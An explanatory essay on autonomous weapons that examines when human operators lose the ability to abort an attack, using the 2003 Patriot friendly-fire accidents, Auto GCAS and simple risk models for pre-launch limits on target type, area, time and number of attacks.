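# The point of no return in autonomous weapons: when people lose the ability to stop an attack, and whether the machine can stop it for them

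## What an autonomous weapon does after a person activates it

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It can be a missile, a drone, a ship's gun or an armed ground vehicle, and it may or may not use artificial intelligence. Sensors take readings of the weapon's surroundings, software compares them with a target description that people wrote in advance, and a match starts the attack. The person who activated the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as the news outlet Anews explained in November 2026. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had just given their expert group two more years to work on rules for such weapons.

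Calling a machine autonomous means little without naming the task, and many weapons do some things by themselves without being autonomous weapons. In their joint report *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and, for legal questions, the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), drew the line at a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting a target and attacking it. By that definition, being able to refuel itself in the air does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) make a similar point in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. They use the example of a self-driving car, which finds its own way through traffic while a person still chooses the destination.

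### The stages of an attack

A loitering munition is a weapon that flies over an area, searching or waiting for a target, before it attacks. It goes through every stage of an attack by itself, so it is a convenient first example.

The attack begins when a person activates the munition by launching it. By then, people have decided what type of target it may attack, in which area and for how long. It needs no further instructions after launch.

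The munition then flies a search pattern over its area while its sensors either pick up signals such as noise, heat or radar emissions, or send out their own signals and read what comes back. Software checks each signal against the stored criteria to identify targets. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that automated target recognition had existed since the 1970s but that its performance still dropped rapidly in cluttered surroundings or bad weather. In a populated area, a weapon that looks for vehicles by their heat and shape might attack a school bus, an example AIV and CAVV take from the British campaign group Article 36.

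Selection is the step in which the software picks an individual object to attack from those that fit the criteria. People have already chosen the class of target, such as enemy radars or tanks. Engagement is the use of force against the selected object. A loitering munition flies into its target, while an air defence system fires at it. Impact is the moment the harm occurs.

These stages can take very different amounts of time. A cruise missile may be in the air for several hours, according to Scharre and Horowitz, while an air defence system may have to react in a split second. The middle stages also repeat. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an update of the earlier report, describes a continuous cycle in which the system observes its surroundings, updates its picture of them, works out what each available action would achieve, picks the most effective one from a predefined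 set, and acts. The action changes the situation and the cycle starts again. A loitering munition may repeat the cycle many times before it finds a match or its time runs out. The Dutch advisers add that when the software cannot carry out its task, the system freezes or does something unintended. The difference matters a good deal if the system is carrying a warhead and nobody can reach it.

### A person in, on or out of the loop

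Most writing sorts weapons by how much a person takes part in these stages. The person is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", where the loop is the process of selecting and attacking specific targets. In 2015, AIV and CAVV drew on Scharre and Horowitz for these categories and gave examples of each.

With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only a target, or a group of targets, that a person has picked. It is autonomous only in how it reaches them. An early case was a German acoustic torpedo of the Second World War. After the submarine's crew had found a ship and aimed at it, the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on underwater microphones and steered towards propeller noise. The Dutch advisers' modern example is the Tomahawk, a cruise missile for attacking targets on land, whose latest version has a communications link that lets operators redirect it in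 flight. Other weapons in the same category, known as "fire-and-forget" weapons, have no such link, so nobody can recall them after launch. A person in the loop has therefore chosen the target but may not be able to call off the attack.

Whether a weapon belongs in this category depends on how people use it as well as on its design. Some air-to-air missiles carry no data about a specific aircraft when the pilot fires them. They fly to a point in space, switch on their seekers and look for anything that meets their parameters. The pilot still selects the target, but only because military procedure requires firing the missile so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view.

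With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets that nobody has picked individually, while an operator watches and can halt it. The Patriot surface-to-air missile system works this way, and so does the Goalkeeper, which defends frigates against incoming missiles. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such supervised defensive systems or were developing them. Countries want these systems because a missile can arrive too soon for a person to approve each shot. But the same speed weakens the supervision. Scharre and Horowitz and the Dutch advisers all concede that operators may not be able to intervene before a wrong engagement occurs. Operators can shut the system down afterwards to prevent further mistakes, and because they usually sit next to it, they can do so at the hardware level even if the software has failed.

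The third category, with a person out of the loop, consists of weapons that select and attack targets by themselves and that nobody can halt after activation. An example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radar installations. It flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks if it detects an enemy radar that meets its criteria. Its operators know the type of target, the area and the time period, but not which radar it will hit or whether it will hit one at all. In early 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find no other loitering munition of this kind in operational use. Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen still knew of no offensive weapons, apart from loitering ones, that could find and engage targets autonomously.

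CNAS (2015) distinguished the first two categories by whether the machine waits for a person. A machine with a person in the loop stops until the person acts, while one with a person on the loop continues unless the person intervenes. If the operator is distracted, confused or cut off, the attack therefore does not start in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

A weapon can also change category in the middle of an attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes weapons that operate under human control until the connection fails, when on-board software takes over and completes the attack. Ukrainian firms have pursued this "last mile" autonomy to counter Russian electronic warfare. During a lost link, when the weapon and its operator cannot communicate, a person who was in the loop at launch is out of it at impact. The paper also discusses systems with more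 autonomy, which would receive a broad goal and plan their own attack. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat is among the aircraft under development in this direction, though the usual aim is for such aircraft to fly under a human pilot's direction.

### The narrow loop and the wider loop

In 2015, AIV and CAVV distinguished two loops because they thought the phrase "out of the loop" misleadingly suggests that people have nothing to do with the attack. The narrow loop is the selection and engagement of a specific target, which an autonomous weapon carries out alone. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, which in NATO has six phases: (1) commanders set their objectives, (2) staff develop and rank possible targets, (3) staff compare the available weapons with those targets, (4) the commander decides and assigns forces, (5) units plan the mission in detail and carry it out, and (6) they assess the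 result. People activate the weapon in the fifth phase. By then they should have established that the targets are military ones, estimated the likely harm to civilians and chosen a weapon that suits the situation.

On this view, a human decision is still part of the attack but comes earlier. A rifleman makes the definitive decision to use force just before firing, while a commander using an autonomous weapon makes it when deploying and activating the weapon. By then, the commander has to know how likely the sensors are to misread a signal, whether the programmed criteria leave room for attacks on false targets, and whether there are civilians in the area. The Dutch advisers even deny that the weapon decides anything. They say it responds to what its sensors detect by following rules that people defined.

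This seems right as an account of where the rules come from, but it is less helpful about what happens when the facts change. A commander may correctly judge that an area contains no civilians, and an hour later a bus may drive into it. If no human supervises the weapon, the wider loop does not ensure that anyone will learn about the bus, or be able to act, between activation and the assessment afterwards. People disagree about whether judgement exercised before launch is nevertheless enough.

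The advisers accepted that their argument would not cover a weapon that acted on rules it had made or learned for itself and ran the entire process, from setting the objective to choosing the time and place of attack. They wrote that such a weapon would leave people "beyond the wider loop". In 2015 they considered it unlikely within the next few decades and doubted that any state would want one.

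### Definitions with and without a human stop

AIV and CAVV defined an autonomous weapon in 2015 as one that "without human intervention, selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria". Their definition adds that a person has decided to deploy it knowing that an attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". Only weapons with a person out of the loop, such as the Harpy, meet this definition. It excludes Patriot and Goalkeeper because their operators can intervene.

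Other definitions include weapons that a person can still stop. *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2015) describes a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" as one that has the characteristics of an autonomous weapon but whose operators can "intervene to halt its operation". Wood and colleagues count as autonomous any weapon system that can select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input", whether or not a person could prevent the attack. A Patriot battery in its supervised mode would be an autonomous weapon under either of these definitions but not under the Dutch one.

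Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ too. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares definitions from states and from organisations such as NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It found that each definition draws attention to different aspects of the weapons and so leads to a different approach to the ethical and legal problems. In its reply to the advisers' 2022 update, the Dutch government said there was no international agreement on a definition or on the distinction between full and partial autonomy.

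By then the advisers had changed their own usage. Their update keeps the 2015 definition but drops the loop terms, which had not proved helpful in international discussions. It also lists the Harpy as a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one that cannot change its own criteria or initiate lethal force without human intervention. But the Harpy seems to fit the 2015 definition as well as it did then. The new label is correct only if launching the weapon counts as the human intervention. The update then adopts a five-level scale of autonomy developed by Noel Sharkey and elaborated by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. At the fourth level, the weapon selects and attacks targets under a supervisor who can abort the attack. At the fifth, people have no further involvement after activation.

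Defining autonomous weapons as only those that people cannot stop after activation has the advantage of singling out the weapons people control least. But it treats this as a fixed property of the weapon, when people's ability to stop it can vary from one attack to the next. An operator may have a way to stop an attack but too little time to use it, and a drone with a working communication link at launch may have lost it by the time it finds a target. Under the broader definition, a weapon can be autonomous whether or not a person can stop it, so that ability has to be established in each case.

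A weapon's sophistication is separate from whether a person approves each attack. An automatic system gives a simple, fixed response to a trigger. A mine works this way, and no person approves the explosion when someone sets it off. An autonomous system carries out a task without human input, sometimes under complicated rules. An adaptive system changes its behaviour during use, by replanning or by learning, in ways that no person specified for that occasion.

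Scharre and Horowitz point out that weapons nobody can call back are as old as the sling and stone. The ability to redirect or abort a projectile in flight is recent. But someone using a sling picks the target before releasing the stone, whereas people can lose the ability to intervene in an autonomous weapon's attack while the target is still unknown, perhaps before the target has entered the area. After that, only the weapon's own behaviour can prevent a mistake. For any given attack, we therefore need to know who or what can still stop it, and until when.

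## The last moment at which a person can stop the attack

An order to abort works only if it reaches the weapon while the weapon still has time to carry it out. Before that, someone has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the attack and send the order. These steps take time, so people lose the ability to prevent the harm some time before impact, and earlier than the weapon itself does.

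### Timing the two stops

The last human stop is the time of impact minus the time that the whole sequence takes:

*last human stop = impact − (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to carry out)*

The weapon can begin to abort without waiting for an order, so only the final step counts towards the last machine stop:

*last machine stop = impact − time to carry out*

Suppose a loitering munition is flying towards a truck at 50 metres a second. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Its operator needs 3 seconds to notice a problem and 5 to decide what to do. The order to abort takes 1 second to arrive, and the munition needs 4 seconds to turn away. The munition covers 650 metres in those 13 seconds.

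| Step | Time it takes | Distance from the target when it begins |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices the problem | 3 s | 650 m |
| The operator decides to abort | 5 s | 500 m |
| The order travels to the munition | 1 s | 250 m |
| The munition turns away | 4 s | 200 m |

The operator can therefore stop the attack in response to a new problem until the munition is 650 metres from the target, and the machine can do so until 200 metres. If a child runs up to the truck when the munition is 600 metres away, the operator will see the child and send the order to abort, but it will arrive when the munition is 150 metres from the truck and can no longer turn in time. For the nine seconds between 650 and 200 metres, only the machine can abort in response to a new problem. An operator who had already decided to abort could still send the order as late as 250 metres, but only for a problem that was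 visible before the munition passed 650 metres.

The estimate for the machine stop is a little optimistic because it leaves out the time the munition's software needs to detect the child. If detection takes half a second, the child has to appear while the munition is still more than 225 metres away.

Both distances double at twice the speed, to 1,300 and 400 metres. If the link is lost, orders no longer arrive, so the last moment at which a person can stop the attack is when the connection fails. Operators' reaction times also vary, and a stop that relies on the average will come too late roughly half the time. A safety margin based on the formula should therefore use the times of a slow operator who is performing poorly.

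With an autonomous weapon, nobody knows the time of impact until the weapon has selected a target. Suppose the munition selects the truck from 500 metres away. Ten seconds remain before impact, but the human sequence takes thirteen. The operator could have called off the whole search earlier, but could not have seen what the munition had selected in time to prevent the attack.

### States past recovery

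Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, describes these limits more generally. The state of a system is everything about it that affects what can happen next, such as its position, speed and direction. Let *H* be the set of states in which the harm has occurred. A state *x* is past recovery if every course of action open to the system eventually leads from *x* into *H*.

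Robotics researchers call a state in which a collision can no longer be avoided an inevitable collision state. Whether a vehicle is in one depends on its distance from the obstacle, its speed and the actions available. A car that can slow down by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but about 56 metres to stop from 30. If the car is 50 metres from a wall at the higher speed, a driver who can only brake will hit the wall, but a driver who also has room to swerve may avoid it.

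Viability theory, a related branch of mathematics, defines the same boundary using the safe states, those from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits. These states form the "viability kernel". Once a system leaves the kernel, it will break a limit whatever anyone does.

The recoverable set is smaller when a human operator has to stop the attack. In the munition example, the order arrives nine seconds after the first sign of a problem, and the munition carries on as before in the meantime. People can therefore prevent the harm only if the munition will still be in a recoverable state when the order arrives. If the machine detects the problem, it could prevent the harm in all of these cases, and also in some where the order would arrive too late.

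This account assumes that we know which outcomes count as harm. A munition that turns away from a truck and hits a house replaces one harm with another. Nobody can predict exactly how people nearby will move, either, so in practice a designer has to estimate the probability that an abort will work and decide how much risk to accept.

### A machine that takes over at the last instant

Fighter aircraft already carry software that acts when it is too late for the pilot to do so. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls an aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's present and projected position with the terrain nearby, and begins a recovery "at the last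 instant". An earlier takeover would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose. The pilot does not have to do anything, though Defence Blog reports that there is an override.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system has a good record. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighter units, reports that the test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, though that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560. By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s. The laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one case in which a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the F-16 upright. The F-35 has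 had the system since 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing the F-16 version in March 2026.

The laboratory also attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. Those figures come from the organisation that developed the system. The count of saves leaves out any unnecessary takeovers and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

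Auto GCAS shows that a machine can still intervene when it is too late for a person to do so. But its task is easier than a weapon's would be. The ground is fixed and mapped, hitting it is always a mistake, and the right response is nearly always to climb. A weapon is supposed to hit something, so to abort at the right moment, its software would have to recognise that it had selected the wrong target. The error that caused it to select that target may also prevent it from recognising the mistake.

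### Stops that exist only on paper

A weapon can have a working abort command that nobody will use in time because the operator cannot see the target. The law of war requires attackers to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, but an operator without a view of the target will not notice this.

In the simplest case, the operator gets no useful information from the scene. The radio link may carry orders to the munition but no pictures back, or the pictures may be too poor to tell a school bus from an army truck. The time to notice is then indefinitely long, and the last human stop comes before the munition encounters its target. Delayed video has a milder effect. If the operator sees the picture four seconds late, the formula must include that delay, which would move the human stop in the earlier example from 650 to 850 metres.

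An operator may also have too many weapons to watch. If one person supervises 12 of the munitions and looks at each for five seconds in turn, a problem that arises just after the operator looks away may go unnoticed for about a minute. If noticing the problem takes 60 seconds instead of 3, the sequence takes 70 seconds, and the operator loses the ability to stop the attack 3,500 metres from the target. Software could alert the operator to the munition that needs attention, but the operator would then depend on the software to find the problem.

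Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, expect the number of robots per person to grow, and argue that people will have to move from controlling robots to commanding them. Their model is mission command, in which military leaders state their intent and the risk they will accept, and let subordinates decide how to proceed. The usual demand is for meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how much human involvement the use of force requires. They regard this demand as a form of micromanagement. Command may be the only workable arrangement when one person has dozens of robots, but it does not give that person a way to stop each attack, and adopting it mostly means accepting that there will not be one.

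Even with good information and only one weapon to watch, an operator may trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to assume that all is well because the machine has raised no alarm. In the formula, it lengthens the time to notice and makes the operator less likely to decide to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, draws on research into decision aids for urgent tasks to argue that the bias grows stronger when people have less time.

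John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years working on US Army air defence systems. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports considerable evidence that when automation has taken over people's tasks, they are slower to notice something abnormal and slower to take back control. They have less practice and know less about what is going on at that moment. Long periods without trouble also make them complacent. After the accidents of 2003, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

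### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two accidents during the US-led invasion of Iraq prompted the general's question. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and official inquiries examined both accidents.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. US Central Command also investigated and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

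The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, reports that the Patriot missile crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore have stopped the attack simply by holding fire.

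The board found several reasons why the crew did not hold fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice identifying false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through another battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had no codes for one of the two identification signals that might have marked the Tornado as friendly. The other signal failed because of a fault in the aircraft, and the aircrew had no warning of it. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered types from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have.

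After this accident, commanders tried to add a step at which a person could stop an attack. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered them to keep their launchers on standby. The system then could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again.

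On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been, detected a US Navy F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

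An operator can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, so the launch was not the point of no return. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thinks this was hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18, because their screens showed the target as a ballistic missile. He thinks the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do. But according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary of the second inquiry said that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though it gave no details. Someone may well have broken a procedure, but an abort command is of little use to a crew who have no reason to think they are shooting at the wrong target.

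The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war as a whole a substantial success. All nine threatening ballistic missiles were engaged, and none caused damage. But the Board found Patriot's largely automatic way of operating poorly suited to a war with some 41,000 friendly flights and only nine such missiles. Because friendly flights were so common, even software that mistook just one in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine true ones. A crew who believed every alarm would have been right most of the time, and being right that often teaches a crew to stop checking.

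The board recommended more operator oversight and control, but it blamed the operators' trust only in part. The electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the air defence systems were far from sharing one picture of the sky. Twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills officers needed to track aircraft, according to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

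After the accidents, the Army changed its training to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Crews can also shoot down friendly aircraft with little help from automation. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down one F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both crew members of the downed aircraft survived. The Navy's investigation, as reported in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, blamed poor joint training, a lack of forceful backup among the ship's crew and a lack of cohesion in the carrier group. Even when people have time to stop a mistaken attack, they need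 good judgement to do so.

### Would a minimum of five seconds help?

In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when necessary for a mission, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

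The group argues for five seconds on the grounds that people need at least about three to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and Canadian research on telling friend from foe in combat. A driver has to work out where the other cars are, but an operator may have to work out whether the men around a truck are soldiers, which could easily take longer or be impossible from the available picture. The group calls five seconds a deliberately low minimum and says that operators also need training and a display that explains the machine's recommendation.

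The group's own argument casts doubt on the number, however. The group says that an operator cannot process and override the machine's recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. Five seconds for the decision therefore seems too short, unless the operator already understood the situation.

The Tornado case is an even harder test of the proposed five-second minimum. The group puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds, but the Ministry of Defence summary gives the Patriot crew about one minute to decide. The ministry's figure seems better because it comes from an inquiry that had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. A minute is twelve times the proposed minimum, and the crew still fired. They needed better information and more doubt about the software. In the F/A-18 case, a five-second pause after the launchers returned to ready might have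 helped, but only if someone had realised that a launch was pending. Patriot might not have had to observe the minimum anyway, because missile defence is an obvious candidate for the exemption.

A minimum decision time also covers only one of the four times in the formula. Suppose the munition from the first example shows its operator a target and attacks five seconds later unless it receives an order to stop. If the operator takes all five seconds to decide, no time remains for the order to reach the munition and for the munition to turn away. To guarantee that the operator can stop the attack, a rule would have to start the decision period when the operator receives adequate information and end it early enough for those remaining steps.

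The problem would not arise with a person in the loop. The group seems to want this, because it says the rule would make human authorisation the norm and fully autonomous attack an exception that someone has to justify. That may be the most valuable part of the proposal. But a waiting period alone does not achieve it, because a weapon could wait five seconds and then attack without an answer. The law would have to prohibit the attack unless a person authorises it. It would also have to deal with weapons that have lost their communications link, which the group considers the strongest military case for autonomy, even though a waiting period is least useful for them.

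### Bullets and shells

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (CNAS, 2021), by the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, questions why a person must be able to stop an autonomous weapon when nobody can recall a bullet or an artillery shell. Work's example is the CBU-105, a bomb that glides to a group of targets chosen by a person and releases 40 submunitions, each of which can select and attack an armoured vehicle. Only seconds pass between release and attack, so human approval or cancellation of every attack would require 40 operators, one for each submunition. Work points out that nobody has demanded this even of unguided weapons.

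He also warns that a blanket requirement could lead commanders to use unguided weapons instead, which might do more harm to civilians. During the Second World War, half of the bombs that US aircraft dropped on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from the aim point. Even when nobody can recall either weapon, a guided one may be much safer for the people nearby than an unguided one.

No shell could satisfy a rule that a human must be able to stop an attack right up to impact, and neither could many guided missiles, which is a good objection to any such rule. But weapons that can't be recalled still differ in what a person decides before firing. Someone using a gun or a sling has already picked the target, or at least the place. The operator of an autonomous weapon may have chosen only a type of target and an area, and has to hope that this choice will still be right when the weapon finds something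 to attack.

The longer the time between the last chance to stop an attack and the strike, the more can change. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres during a shell's 30-second flight, and 50 kilometres while a munition loiters for an hour. A gunner can look for buses within a few hundred metres of the target before firing, but nobody can check every vehicle that might enter the loitering munition's search area within the hour.

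The two kinds of weapon also fail in different ways. A shell that misses lands near the point the gunner aimed at, so the gunner can estimate the danger to people nearby. If an autonomous weapon mistakes buses for military trucks, it will steer towards a bus anywhere in its search area. Better guidance reduces how far a shell lands from its target, but it makes an autonomous weapon that has misidentified a bus more likely to hit it.

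The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A cruise missile without a communications link may fly for hours towards a building that a person selected, and nobody can stop it if civilians enter the building in the meantime. But before launch, someone could ask who uses the building and at what hours, which is impossible for a target that nobody has identified.

The US military has in practice treated these weapons differently. It used the CBU-105, whose submunitions search at most about 15 acres for a few seconds, in Iraq in 2003. It also developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a loitering munition that could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. The tests succeeded, but according to CNAS the Pentagon never fielded the weapon because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted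 longer. A data link could have let operators intervene, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

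## Limits set before launch

People who cannot recall a weapon can still decide in advance what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The US military has restricted its autonomous weapons this way for decades. According to CNAS, designers code specific classes of target into the recognition software, and the weapon searches only an assigned area for an authorised time. The number of attacks usually depends on how many warheads the weapon carries.

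### What each limit bounds

A limit on target type restricts the weapon to a library of approved targets. Each target has a profile of features that sensors can measure, such as heat, weight, speed, radio emissions or shape, and the weapon attacks only objects that match a profile. A profile that fits one model of tank excludes far more civilian objects than a profile for large vehicles, but the weapon may then fail to identify some of the tanks.

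No profile can capture an object's legal status, because that often depends on what people are doing with it. The CCW's protocol on mines defines a military objective partly by its "nature, location, purpose or use" (*Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an edition of the treaty by GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva). A tank is military by nature. A school becomes a military objective if soldiers fight from it and stops being one when they leave, but it may look the same to a sensor throughout. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that technical profiles alone are not enough to prevent unlawful attacks. They are most worried about weapons that target people, and about profiles that also fit vehicles civilians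 drive.

The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit all others to attacking objects that are military by nature. The software would then not have to determine how people are using a building, but it could still attack a tank whose crew was trying to surrender.

Limiting the area where a weapon may attack also limits how many objects it can come across. Planners can set the boundary on a map and mark places inside it, such as hospitals, that the weapon must not strike. They can also fix the weapon in place. CAPTOR, a US mine from 1979, sat anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships, nothing civilian was at that depth, and friendly submarines knew which waters to avoid.

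Few places are as empty as the deep sea, and an area limit does not stop civilians from entering. The area may also have to grow if the target moves. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew towards a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched everywhere the ship could have gone since launch. A ship that can do 30 knots may be anywhere within 28 kilometres after half an hour, so the search area is about 2,400 square kilometres. After an hour it is four times as large.

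A time limit restricts how long the weapon can act on what people knew at launch, though conditions can still change before it expires. A timer or the fuel supply can enforce the limit. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a loitering munition that the Pentagon never fielded, could search more ground when its search area was closer, because it arrived with more fuel and so had more time to search. Pentagon policy requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time frame that fits the commander's intentions, or else end them or seek human input. A time limit therefore needs an instruction for what the weapon does when time runs out, such as switching itself off, flying back or destroying itself.

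Limiting the number of attacks limits the total harm. The hardware often sets this number: a loitering munition that flies into its target can attack only once, while a CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions. If a weapon carries several missiles, its software can count them and stop at a preset number. The limit does not make each attack more likely to be right, and one large warhead may kill more people than ten small ones. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect users to know the type of munition as well as the number. If an army launches a thousand weapons with one warhead each, the limit per weapon is also not useful unless somebody is counting the weapons.

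### Estimating wrongful attacks

A simple model shows how the limits work together. In this model, a look-alike is any object similar enough to the target that the software might confuse the two.

*expected wrongful attacks = look-alikes per square kilometre × area searched × chance of misidentifying each one*

The expected number of wrongful attacks cannot exceed the number of attacks the weapon is allowed to make. As an invented example, suppose a munition searches for military trucks in an area of 100 square kilometres with 0.02 buses per square kilometre, and mistakes 5 percent of the buses it meets for trucks. The area contains two buses on average, so the expected number of wrongful attacks per mission is 0.02 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.1, or about one in every ten missions.

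| Situation | Look-alikes in the area | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km², 0.02 look-alikes per km² | 2 | 0.1 |
| Double the area (200 km²) | 4 | 0.2 |
| Double the radius (400 km²) | 8 | 0.4 |
| 100 km² near a town, 2 look-alikes per km² | 200 | 10, or 1 if the weapon can attack only once |

Doubling the area doubles the expected number of wrongful attacks. Planners who think in terms of distance may underestimate this, because doubling the radius of a circular area quadruples the expected number. Near the town, the limit on the number of attacks prevents nine of the ten expected mistakes, but the one remaining attack will almost certainly hit a bus unless the munition finds a real target first.

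Capping the result also overstates the risk somewhat when the expected number of mistakes is close to the limit. A munition with one warhead that would misidentify one bus on average will sometimes misidentify none and sometimes two, but it can attack only one. If the mistakes occur at random, the chance of a wrongful attack is about 63 percent rather than 100 percent.

More seriously, the model assumes that civilians stay where they are. If three more buses drive into the first area every hour, a munition that searches for two hours may meet eight buses instead of two, and the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The length of the search therefore matters, even though the formula leaves it out. The model also assumes that buses are spread evenly over the countryside. If the second hundred square kilometres contain a town, doubling the area will much more than double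 the risk.

The risk also depends on how often the munition scans each bus. Suppose it passes the same two buses ten times. If every scan has an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance of misidentifying a given bus at least once is 40 percent, and the expected number of buses misidentified at least once is 0.8. But if the error comes from something permanent, such as the shape of the bus, the software will classify the bus the same way each time, and the extra scans add no risk.

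Errors with a common cause are more dangerous when there are many weapons. Imagine 100 munitions, each with one warhead and its own area containing two buses. If the software has a 5 percent chance of mistaking each bus for a truck, and the errors are independent, about ten munitions will attack a bus each day. Suppose instead that the software is perfect except when the sun is low and the air is hazy, which happens one day in 20, and that it then mistakes every bus for a truck. The error rate per bus is still 5 percent over time, but all 100 munitions attack a bus on the same day and none do on the other 19. The daily average falls to five because each munition can attack only one of its two buses. But commanders who had seen only faultless missions would have no reason to expect 100 attacks in one day. Limits on each weapon do not prevent this, so there should also be a limit on how many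 weapons with the same software are searching at once.

The chance of misidentification is the hardest figure to obtain, because people have to estimate it from tests before the weapon is used in battle. Militaries have had a similar problem for over a century with weapons that are supposed to become harmless on their own.

### Weapons that become harmless

A sea mine that drifts away from the ship that laid it can sink any vessel it touches, and nobody can call it back. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 therefore prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they have missed.

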